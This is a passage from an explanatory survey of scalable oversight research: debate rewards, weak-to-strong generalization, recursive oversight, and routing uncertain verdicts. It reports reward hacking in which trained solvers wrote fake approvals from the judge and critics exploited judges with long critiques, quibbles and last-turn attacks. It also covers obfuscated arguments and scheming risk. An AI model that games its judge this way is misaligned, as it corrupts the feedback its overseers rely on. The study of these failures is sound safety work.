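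They also tried leaving the cut-off at 50% and raising the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85. This required dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would otherwise have cancelled much of the change. With Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, Llama then refused 1% of the former-state capitals and Qwen2.5-7B refused 5%. But Qwen2.5-7B gave wrong answers to 33% of new questions, twice as many as a model trained on the answer key with the same reward for abstaining. The judge was too lenient to teach the model when to abstain, and raising the reward for abstaining didn't make up for that.

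Yue and Vance recommend a check before training. The developer collects answers that the untrained model gives consistently, has the judge score them, and counts rejections by type of question. The model is likely to stop answering the types of question that the judge mostly rejects. For Llama, this count predicted refusals moderately well with the strict cut-off but poorly with a lenient one. It can also miss a problem inside a broad type. For example, questions about capitals had few rejections overall because most of the training questions were about familiar countries.

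The same thing could happen in constitutional training, where a judge that is unsure about a sensitive subject might reject good answers while accepting refusals. Yue and Vance looked for this by having two judges score two untrained models' answers to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests. The judges rejected some harmless answers, but the rejections were not concentrated in particular categories, so they could not test the effect and trained no models on this task.

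## Should debaters be rewarded by how sure the judge is?

In debate, one model argues for an answer, another argues against it or for a rival answer, and a judge who may know less than either decides which to believe. The second model helps the judge find flaws that the judge would otherwise have to find alone. Training makes each model more likely to produce the kind of argument that did well with the judge. Supporters of debate expect lies to be harder to defend than true claims, so training models to win should also train them to give true answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a different technique with a similar name, in which several models exchange answers and then vote, without a judge who picks a winner.

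To train the debaters, the developer has to turn the judge's decision into a reward. The simplest choice is a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The alternative is to reward each debater with the probability the judge assigns to its side, so if the judge is 65% sure of A, A gets 0.65 and B gets 0.35.

Suppose a better speech raises the judge's probability for a debater's answer from 55% to 65%. The debater would have won anyway, so its win-or-loss reward stays at 1. If the speech instead raises the probability from 45% to 55%, the verdict changes and that reward rises from 0 to 1. A confidence reward equal to the judge's probability rises by 0.10 in both cases. A developer can also use the logarithm of the probability, or its logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as the reward. The table shows how much each reward rises when the judge's probability rises by ten percentage points.

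| Judge's probability | Win or loss | Probability | Log-probability | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 11% | 0 | 0.10 | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| 45% to 55% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 55% to 65% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 89% to 99% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 2.50 |

With win-or-loss rewards, a speech changes the reward only if it moves the judge's confidence across 50%. Confidence rewards give feedback on every speech, including those in one-sided debates. But they also reward a losing debater for making the judge less sure. A debater who raises the judge's confidence in its answer from 5% to 35% earns 0.30, although the judge still rejects the answer.

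The contrast between confidence-based and win-or-loss rewards depends on the judge always choosing the answer it rates more likely. If the judge picks each answer with probability equal to its confidence in that answer, the two rewards are the same on average, but the win-or-loss reward is noisier.

### Training debaters with a calibrated judge

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared several ways of turning a judge's confidence into a training signal. The debaters, copies of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, argued about short stories that the judge could not read. One defended the correct answer to a question, and the other the most tempting wrong answer. Each gave two speeches, and the judge saw only those speeches and the passages they quoted.

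The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which had to be fine-tuned before its confidence was usable. Its probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, so a confidence reward would have been almost the same as a win-or-loss reward. It also agreed with a lone advocate 72% of the time, even though the advocate defended the correct answer only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 1,600 transcripts, using verdicts and confidence levels from human judges. Afterwards, the probabilities it assigned to the tokens for each debater's name were well calibrated.

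They then changed the DPO loss to make use of these probabilities. At each of its turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's score $C$ was the judge's final confidence in that side, averaged over the debates that followed from the speech. The training target for preferring the first speech over the second was

$$P = \sigma\bigl(\gamma\,(C_1 - C_2)\bigr)$$

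with $\gamma=7$. This is a soft label, so a small difference in the judge's confidence gives a target close to 50%. Speeches that leave the judge at 65% and 55% get a target of 67%, and so do speeches that leave the judge at 55% and 45%. The loss also included a small term that made the better speech more likely.

In a preliminary test, Arnesen and colleagues trained four models, each on a different form of reward, and had them debate one another. Three of the rewards were graded, and they adjusted $\gamma$ so that these three put the same total weight on the preferred speeches. The fourth model learned from binary labels. The table shows how often the models trained on the logit and the log-probability won.

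| Reward | Against the model before DPO | Against binary labels | Against the probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 76% | 71% | 42% |
| Log-probability | 79% | 67% | 41% |

All three graded rewards beat binary labels, and the plain probability did best. One possible reason is that the logit exaggerates changes near 0% and 100%, and the log-probability exaggerates changes near 0%. A judge's probabilities may be least reliable at these extremes.

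This result seems to favor rewarding debaters by confidence, but the binary labels were also based on the judge's confidence rather than on who won. They marked whichever speech left the judge more confident as fully preferred, so a speech that ended at 65% beat one that ended at 55%, although both would have won the debate. The experiment therefore shows that the size of the difference in confidence is useful, but not what happens if training uses only the verdict, which Arnesen and colleagues never tried. They also compared the rewards by win rate, which measures how well a model persuades the judge, and a more persuasive debater need not leave the judge better informed.

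With the probability reward, the judge's measured accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with fully trained debaters than with the same models before DPO. The judge had received no further training, and the debaters' reward did not depend on which answer was correct. For comparison, other models were trained as "consultants", which argue for an assigned answer with no opponent. The consultants also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

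This may be because, after training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98 between win rates). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

Rebuttal seems to have mattered little. Judges were just as accurate after one round of speeches as after two. When they read two consultants' speeches side by side, they reached 75% accuracy, compared with 77% for debate. Most of the benefit came from seeing arguments for both answers.

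The researchers also assigned each debater its answer, so training could not make the models choose true answers more often, which is the result a developer most wants. Michael said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the research had produced more accurate supervisors but not yet more accurate models.

### Paying by the share of votes

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. The model chose its own answer to each problem. The same model, with a different prompt, then acted as a critic and argued that the solution was wrong. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge alone solved 67% of the problems. The model being trained started slightly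 below this level but soon passed it.

The judge read each exchange eight times and voted each time on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic received the rest, so a six-to-two split in the solver's favor gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Voting also avoids the problem of the judge putting too much probability on its verdict token.

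The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. The 72.6% figure pools three training runs and the 74.7% figure pools four, but the 77.3% figure comes from a single run.

The larger difference appeared after the peak. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that imitated the judge or the critic approving the answer, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. This plateau matters for tasks without an answer key, where a developer can't tell when to stop training.

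Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily during training without a critic, but stayed stable for much longer with one.

These results support debate, but they don't show whether rewards should depend on the judge's confidence. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Arnesen and colleagues compared the vote share with a single verdict as the reward. In Kenton and colleagues' main runs, the solver's reward was its share of eight votes, both with and without a critic.

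A single vote would give the same average reward, but with more noise. If the judge accepts a solution 75% of the time, the reward's standard deviation is 0.43 with one vote and 0.15 with the average of eight. Kenton and colleagues say they average the votes to reduce this noise. Using the majority verdict of the eight votes would be a bigger change than using a single vote, because five votes for a solution would then earn the same reward as eight.

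The closest test Kenton and colleagues ran had no critic. The judge compared two solutions and gave the better one a reward of 1 and the other 0. The solver exploited this judge faster than it exploited the usual judge, which assessed a single solution. But the comparing judge also had a different task, and Kenton and colleagues attribute the faster exploitation to its preference for qualities other than correctness. In early experiments they also let the judge declare a draw in debates, and the results were no better than training without a critic.

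### A critic that exploits the judge

The critic can also learn to fool the judge. In early runs without a limit on length, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for longer ones. This stabilised training, but a word limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues believe that a debater will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it.

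Even with the limit, the critic learned to quibble about wording, for example about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These objections occasionally won it some of the votes but rarely a majority, so a reward based on the majority verdict would usually have given it nothing for them. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that scoring debaters by the judge's confidence can reward them for creating doubt.

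Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about a dishonest critic, because the developer keeps only the solver's first answer after training. The critic may lie as long as the solver learns to give better answers. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. Still, they count the critic's use of capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws among the main weaknesses of their results.

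A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, shows that a solver can improve even while the critic is fooling the judge. A Qwen model solved mathematics problems under a weaker judge, and its answers became more accurate. Meanwhile, the critic learned to argue against every solution, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic spoke twice, it sometimes called the solution correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The evidence is thin, since the published comparison used one random seed and the model could already solve most of the problems.

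Confidence rewards have an advantage over win-or-loss rewards when the solver faces such a critic. Suppose the critic's attacks leave the judge 40% sure of a sound solution and 10% sure of a flawed one. A win-or-loss reward gives the solver zero for both, so it learns nothing from the pair. The confidence reward is still 0.30 higher for the sound solution, and subtracting the average reward removes any reduction shared by both. The critic does harm when it lowers the judge's confidence in good solutions as much as it can and in bad ones less, or when it makes the judge equally doubtful about all of them.

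### When doubt carries information

A drop in the judge's confidence should reduce the solver's reward only if the critic knows something that the judge doesn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested when this is so in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. They paired five stronger models with weaker judges and compared debate with an advocate arguing alone. The critic was free to agree with the proposed answer. They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

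Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones in the three pairings where debate helped, but had almost no advantage in the other two. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone did not predict whether debate would help. The critic also had to be better at checking than the particular judge it was paired with.

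The judges also behaved differently. In the successful pairings, they checked the critic's objections against the problem. In one of the failed pairings, the judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. It summarised what the two sides had said instead. If a judge's confidence reflects which side sounded surer, rewarding debaters by that confidence trains them to sound sure.

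Where debate worked, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers. That rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected about as many right answers as before. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from later rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues measured only the judge's verdicts and trained no debaters, so rebuttals might still be useful during training. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning, letting the solver answer the critic made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate.

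Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also involved the most capable models. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account by Elasky and colleagues that adds mathematics problems, describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. The practical advice for developers is much the same, which is to check before training, using questions with known answers, that the critic outperforms the judge and that the judge tests what the critic says.

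### Arguments that nobody can check

A debater with a false answer may not need to convince the judge that it is true. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that, in debates between people, a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution to it.

This problem is most damaging in recursive debate, where the debaters break a disputed claim into smaller ones until they reach one that the judge can check. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and finding that step would take more computation than either debater has. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but has to guess which step to challenge, and has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. Otherwise, the judge checks a sound step and the dishonest debater wins.

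A judge who has learned to distrust such arguments might stop at 50% instead. With confidence rewards, the dishonest debater would then earn 0.50, compared with perhaps 0.05 after a clear refutation. Hard but honest arguments would also leave this judge at 50%. True answers to difficult questions would then earn no more than false ones, so training would no longer favour the truth on those questions, even though the judge's doubt was reasonable.

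In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have one of the debaters state how uncertain a claim is. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues in the same way on that subclaim until it reaches a question a person can judge. If neither side can find an error in the other's position, the estimator wins.

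In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 steps a 99% probability of being correct. The prover can't gain by challenging these figures. If it says that the probability of a randomly chosen step is too low, it is right by 1 point in 99 cases and wrong by 99 points in the other, which averages to zero. Yet a 1% doubt about each of 100 steps adds up to one expected error, which is enough to reject the conclusion, so the estimator can defeat the argument without finding the mistake.

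The same method can defeat a true argument. Suppose the conclusion depends on all 100 steps, and every step is sound. An estimator that can't check the steps could still give each one 99%. The prover can show that each figure is too low, but only by one point, and together those small doubts still make the conclusion look unlikely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for a true claim only if the prover can find a stable way to break it down, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. An argument with 100 pieces of evidence that needs only 60 of them to hold would survive a 1% doubt about each. They give the example of a programmer who supplies so many tests that the code is probably correct even if any one test proves little.

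### What the guarantee assumes

An honest prover is guaranteed to beat any estimator, however much computation the estimator has, if the prover has a stable breakdown into subclaims that it can solve. An honest estimator is guaranteed to beat a dishonest prover on average, even when the argument is unstable or obfuscated, and needs only about as much computation as the prover. The method therefore rejects a true claim if the prover can't find a stable breakdown of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the estimator can't tell true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. A model trained this way could be safe but unhelpful on questions whose only known proofs are long and delicate.

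Stability was also the hardest part to define. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected an error in the main theorem of the proof's first version. The July 2026 version defines stability by changes in each subclaim's own probability, whereas the original used probabilities that depended on the other subclaims.

The second half of the guarantee also assumes that the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then finds a near-best response to it. The proof builds a suitable estimator by repeatedly playing a fixed prover against itself. A developer would probably train both at once. The proof also doesn't show that ordinary training will find the strategies it describes.

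In the one attempt to train such a prover and estimator, the estimator's calibration did not reliably improve. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long stories. It trained the estimator to minimise its Brier score, with a stronger language model deciding which subclaims were true, and trained the prover with GRPO. In a sample debate after training, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the story. The prover often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim.

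Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, but their experiment can't distinguish this from the weakness of the models. In the main run, the prover barely changed during training, so the estimator never faced an opponent that had learned to exploit its mistakes. They do not think the result refutes the theory, and they did not test obfuscated arguments.

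## What if the overseer is weaker than the model, or is itself overseen?

An overseer who knows less than the model may doubt the model's correct answers. Giving less weight to verdicts the overseer is unsure of then protects the model from some bad feedback, but the model's own confidence may be a better guide to which verdicts are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small language models in place of people who supervise a model more capable than themselves.

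The researchers trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, and the student scores 90% when trained on correct answers but 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels, the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

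Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks converted into yes-or-no questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of it. Students also learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data.

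### Letting the student overrule its supervisor

To reduce this copying, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which mixes the supervisor's label with the student's own verdict:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f_t)$$

Here $f$ is the student's probability that the answer is yes, $f_w$ is the supervisor's, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for soft labels. The student's verdict $\hat f_t$ is 1 if $f$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The threshold moves so that half of each batch counts as yes, because half of the correct answers in these datasets were yes. Over the first fifth of training, the weight $\alpha$ grows from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

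This is the same as training on a single soft label, $(1-\alpha)f_w+\alpha\hat f_t$. Suppose the supervisor gives yes a 70% chance and $\alpha=0.75$. If the student's verdict is no, the target for yes is $0.25\times0.70$, or 17.5%. If the student's verdict is yes, the target is 92.5%. Even if the supervisor gave yes a 100% chance, the target would be only 25% when the student's verdict is no. The supervisor therefore has most of its influence early in training, while $\alpha$ is small, and through what the student learns from other examples. The student's verdict is all-or-nothing, so a probability just above the threshold counts the same as one near 100%.

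The confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% in the most favourable case, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But smaller students did slightly worse than with ordinary training, and the loss helped little or did harm on some datasets, for example when the supervisor and student were close in size. Balancing the verdicts is practical only for questions with few possible answers. For reward modelling, unsupervised fine-tuning on the reward-modelling data worked best.

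The students may also have had unusually good reason to disagree with their supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that the text used to train the large models already contained human-level answers to such tasks. A model working on problems beyond human ability would have fewer such answers to draw on.

The supervisor's confidence was less useful, even though it was generally well calibrated. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident 5% to 20% of labels helped when about 60% of all its labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. This is consistent with the gains Afzali and colleagues got from selecting confident labels, since their small annotator was also often wrong. The likely drawback is that confident labels tend to be on easy examples. When Burns and colleagues trained models on correct labels and kept the number of examples fixed, leaving out the harder examples usually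 lowered accuracy.

### A loss that uses both confidences

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, made a simpler change: they swapped the roles of student and supervisor in the loss. With an ordinary soft label $p$, the push on the student's margin $d$ is $p-\sigma(d)$. Swapping the roles gives reverse cross-entropy, $-\sigma(d)\log p-(1-\sigma(d))\log(1-p)$, and differentiating it gives a push of

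$$\sigma(d)\,(1-\sigma(d))\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logarithm is the supervisor's margin, so doubtful verdicts change the student less. The other two factors are largest when the student is undecided, so a confident student also changes less. Yao and colleagues also tested reverse KL divergence, which replaces the logarithm with $\log\frac{p}{1-p}-d$, so the student stops changing when it matches the supervisor.

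The table uses the two long proofs from earlier, only one of which is sound. The student is 95% sure that the sound one is B, and the supervisor favours A.

| Loss | Push towards A if the supervisor is 55% sure | Push towards A if the supervisor is 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soft label | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Reverse KL | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.14 |

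Like Cao and colleagues' method, discounting verdicts that the student contradicts helps only if the student's confident answers are usually better than the supervisor's.

Yao and colleagues trained models from the GPT-2 family to predict which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless. Reverse KL beat ordinary KL in all 12 combinations of supervisor, student and dataset, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. Adding Burns and colleagues' confidence loss brought only modest gains. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL could amplify extreme errors. The supervisor's margin in the formula has no upper limit, so a supervisor that is wrongly 99.9% sure pushes an undecided student with strength 1.7, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary soft label.

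### Checking what the student knows

A developer can also test the student's confidence before relying on it. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) had the student answer science exam questions with known answers, then trained a classifier to predict the probability that the student would get a question right. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". If P(IK) is above 80% on a new question, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

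The table shows how much of the gap a 14-billion-parameter student recovered under two supervisors, GPT-2 and a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor's labels only | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ (science) | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ (reading) | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA (common sense) | 21% | 27% | 35% |
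| Qwen | SciQ | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen | BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen | CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 45% |

The selective method did best on every dataset. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than GPT-2 itself (62.2% versus 64.9%).

However, choosing between labels accounts for only part of the improvement. With the Qwen supervisor, the average share of the gap recovered rose from 28% to 52%. When Lang and colleagues trained the classifier alongside the student but never used it to choose labels, the average was 42%. Choosing labels raised it to 48%, and adjusting the supervisor's labels raised it to 52%. The student may have benefited from extra training on the science exam.

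The classifier also became unreliable on unfamiliar tasks. When trained on the science exam, it had an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but 0.48 on school mathematics, slightly worse than guessing. If a developer used it there, the student's answers would override the supervisor's almost at random. Training the classifier on mathematics raised its AUROC to 0.69, but that requires mathematics problems with known answers.

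*Trust Functions* (2026) applies a similar check to the supervisor. A separate network learns from labelled examples to predict which of the supervisor's labels are right, and the student trains only on the labels predicted to be most reliable. This network, too, can be trusted only on tasks similar to those it learned from.

### Three overseers, each right nine times in ten

In recursive oversight, one overseer's verdict depends on another's work. Suppose an AI model checks the steps of a long proof, a second model checks the first model's report, and a person uses the second model's report to decide whether to reward the proof. Suppose also that each is right 90% of the time, and that the final verdict is right only if all three are.

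If their errors are independent, the verdict is right $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the time. It is right 90% of the time if all three fail on the same proofs, and 70% of the time if no two fail on the same proof. The three confidence figures are the same in every case, so they don't determine how reliable the chain is.

This affects how strongly the developer should train. With the weight $2p-1$, a verdict that is right 90% of the time gets 0.80, and one that is right 73% of the time gets 0.46. If the person reports 90% confidence on the assumption that the second report is correct, using that number directly would make the training about 1.7 times as strong as it should be. The developer can avoid this by running the whole chain on proofs with known answers and measuring how often the final verdict is right, but can't do the same for problems that nobody can check.

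Shared errors make a chain more reliable when every level must be right, but they make backup checks less reliable. Suppose the three overseers all read the proof, and the developer rejects it if any of them finds a flaw. If each misses 10% of flaws independently, all three miss 0.1% of flaws. If they all miss the same flaws, that figure is 10%, and the second and third overseers add nothing. Reward-model ensembles have the same weakness when their members share errors.

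In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this concern to a plan in which AI agents research how to make their successors safe. People and agents would combine many research results into one estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly overconfident even if every individual result is sound.

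They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose the model initially has a 50% chance of scheming, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. If the shared theory means that all ten provide only as much evidence as one, the chance is 1 in 4.

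Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of shared error. Agents may have the same weights, training data and reward model. Human reviewers share biases, and research projects often use the same methods and assumptions. The resulting dependence can be hard to measure, because a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. It can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

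Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing forms of recursive oversight and debate do not solve this problem. Debate, for example, usually breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, which are easy to recombine, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. Relying on a few key papers would make this easier, but someone would then have to trust the agent that selected them. Bowkis and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment. One of their proposals is to test how well agents predict correlated events.

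### Does confidence follow accuracy up the levels?

Recursive oversight would be more useful if each level were easier to judge than the one below it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 university graduates and multiple-choice exam questions. In one condition, people answered alone. In the others, they chose an answer after reading two AI answers, then two AI critiques of those answers, and then two critiques of those critiques. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

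The table gives the results for hard school mathematics and advanced English when the AI was Qwen2.5-72B.

| What people read | Accuracy, maths | Confidence, maths | Accuracy, English | Confidence, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 43.8% | 2.19 | 34.4% | 3.23 |
| Two AI answers | 68.8% | 3.38 | 67.2% | 3.88 |
| Critiques as well | 70.3% | 3.63 | 64.1% | 3.86 |
| Critiques of critiques as well | 65.6% | 3.47 | 71.9% | 3.81 |

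In mathematics, confidence rose from 2.19 to 3.63 while accuracy rose from 43.8% to 70.3%, and both fell at the last level. The added confidence was therefore justified on average. But most of the rise came when people first saw the AI's answers, which were right 63% of the time without human help. Adding critiques raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, or one question in 64.

In English, accuracy was highest at the last level, although confidence had fallen slightly. People who answered alone were much more confident in English than in mathematics, but less accurate, so weighting verdicts by confidence would have given the English answers more influence even though fewer of them were right. The averages also can't show whether individual verdicts were more likely to be right when people were surer of them, which a confidence weight requires.

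The results were better when people did the work at every level. On easier mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66.3% for people answering alone to 93.8% at the last level, and confidence rose from about 3.2 to 4.0.

AI models did much worse as critics, mainly because they rarely corrected an error shared by both of the answers or critiques they were judging. When Qwen2.5-14B judged two wrong answers, it reached the right answer 1.1% of the time. At the next two levels, where it judged two wrong critiques, it was right 1.6% and 1.3% of the time. When both inputs were right, it was right at least 97% of the time at every level. Later levels of such a chain would mostly repeat a mistake made at the first level, so their agreement would look like stronger evidence than it is.

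### Sending doubtful pairs to a stronger judge

When a verdict is doubtful, a developer can ask a stronger judge instead of training weakly on it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* uses a fast reward model to compare two answers directly, and sends uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before giving a verdict. The reward model's output layer assigns more uncertainty to pairs unlike those in its training data, so it singles out epistemic doubt, which a stronger judge can resolve.

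The table shows results on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons designed to test whether a reward model can distinguish substance from style. Each row compares sending the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 with sending the same number of random pairs.

| Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 9 minutes |
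| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 19 minutes |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 37 minutes |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 50 minutes |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 94 minutes |

Sending the judge 44% of the pairs achieved 69% of the possible gain in 53% of the time. The uncertain pairs took the judge longer than random ones (50 minutes in total against 44), so counting calls to the judge understates the time needed. On RewardBench, where the reward model was already 87.3% accurate, sending 9.2% of the pairs raised accuracy to 89.2%, compared with 92.3% for sending them all.

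The gains were smaller when the researchers used these verdicts in reinforcement learning. Sending 18.3% of pairs to the judge gave a model with 8 billion parameters a win rate of 29.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 28.5% when the pairs were chosen at random and 28.1% without the judge. Some of this difference may be chance, because sending 6.4% of pairs at random lowered the win rate to 26.5%, even though DeepSeek-R1 is much more accurate than the reward model.

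Routing also changed how strongly these pairs influenced the policy. Unless DeepSeek-R1 declared a tie, the training treated its verdict as almost certain, so a pair on which the reward model was uncertain could become one of the strongest influences. On the hardest RM-Bench comparisons, DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time, so about one in five of its verdicts on such pairs would train the policy strongly in the wrong direction. Weighting DeepSeek-R1's verdicts by their confidence would reduce that damage.

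### Sending doubtful cases to people

A second overseer can help even if it is less accurate overall, as long as it does better than the first on the doubtful cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind by having raters judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Their AI rater searched the web and gave 50 verdicts on each sentence. Its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed with the majority.

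The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, while majority votes among people were right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for these sentences, 15% of the total, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could see the AI's search results and selected quotations, their accuracy on the 280 sentences rose to 84.5% and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gains might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

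For these 280 sentences, getting better verdicts helped far more than adjusting the weight of the old ones. If errors are random, a verdict that is right 60.5% of the time should get a weight of 0.21, and 280 such verdicts carry as much information as 12 clean labels. At the accuracy people reached using the AI's evidence, 280 verdicts carry as much as 133 clean labels.

The extra accuracy takes time. In the first experiment, people rated about 25 sentences an hour and each sentence got an average of 5.5 ratings, so rating all 1,918 took roughly 420 hours. With the AI's evidence, people rated about 15 low-confidence sentences an hour. At 5.5 ratings each, the 280 low-confidence sentences would take about 100 hours, which is about a quarter of the time spent on the full set for 15% of the sentences.

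When Jain and colleagues showed people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence along with the evidence, people became more accurate where the AI was right but less accurate where it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. With practice, people improved so much that the evidence alone no longer helped, and showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer who wants an independent second opinion should therefore hide the first overseer's verdict from the second.

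Routing by confidence can't catch mistakes the first overseer is sure about. The AI rater made about 236 errors, only about 111 of which were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 were above the confidence cut-off, so they would have remained even if people had judged every doubtful sentence perfectly. The same problem arises with preferences, where Jain and colleagues consider people more accurate than AI by definition. If a user wants a short answer and an AI judge is 95% sure that the long one is better, the developer would never think to ask the user.

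## How can an overseer's confidence be wrong or be gamed?

Weighting verdicts by confidence makes a confident mistake more harmful than equal weighting would, because it gives less weight to the doubtful verdicts that might have outweighed the mistake. An overseer may simply misjudge its own reliability. The policy may also mislead the overseer, if training rewards the policy for changing the overseer's confidence.

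### Judges that are too sure

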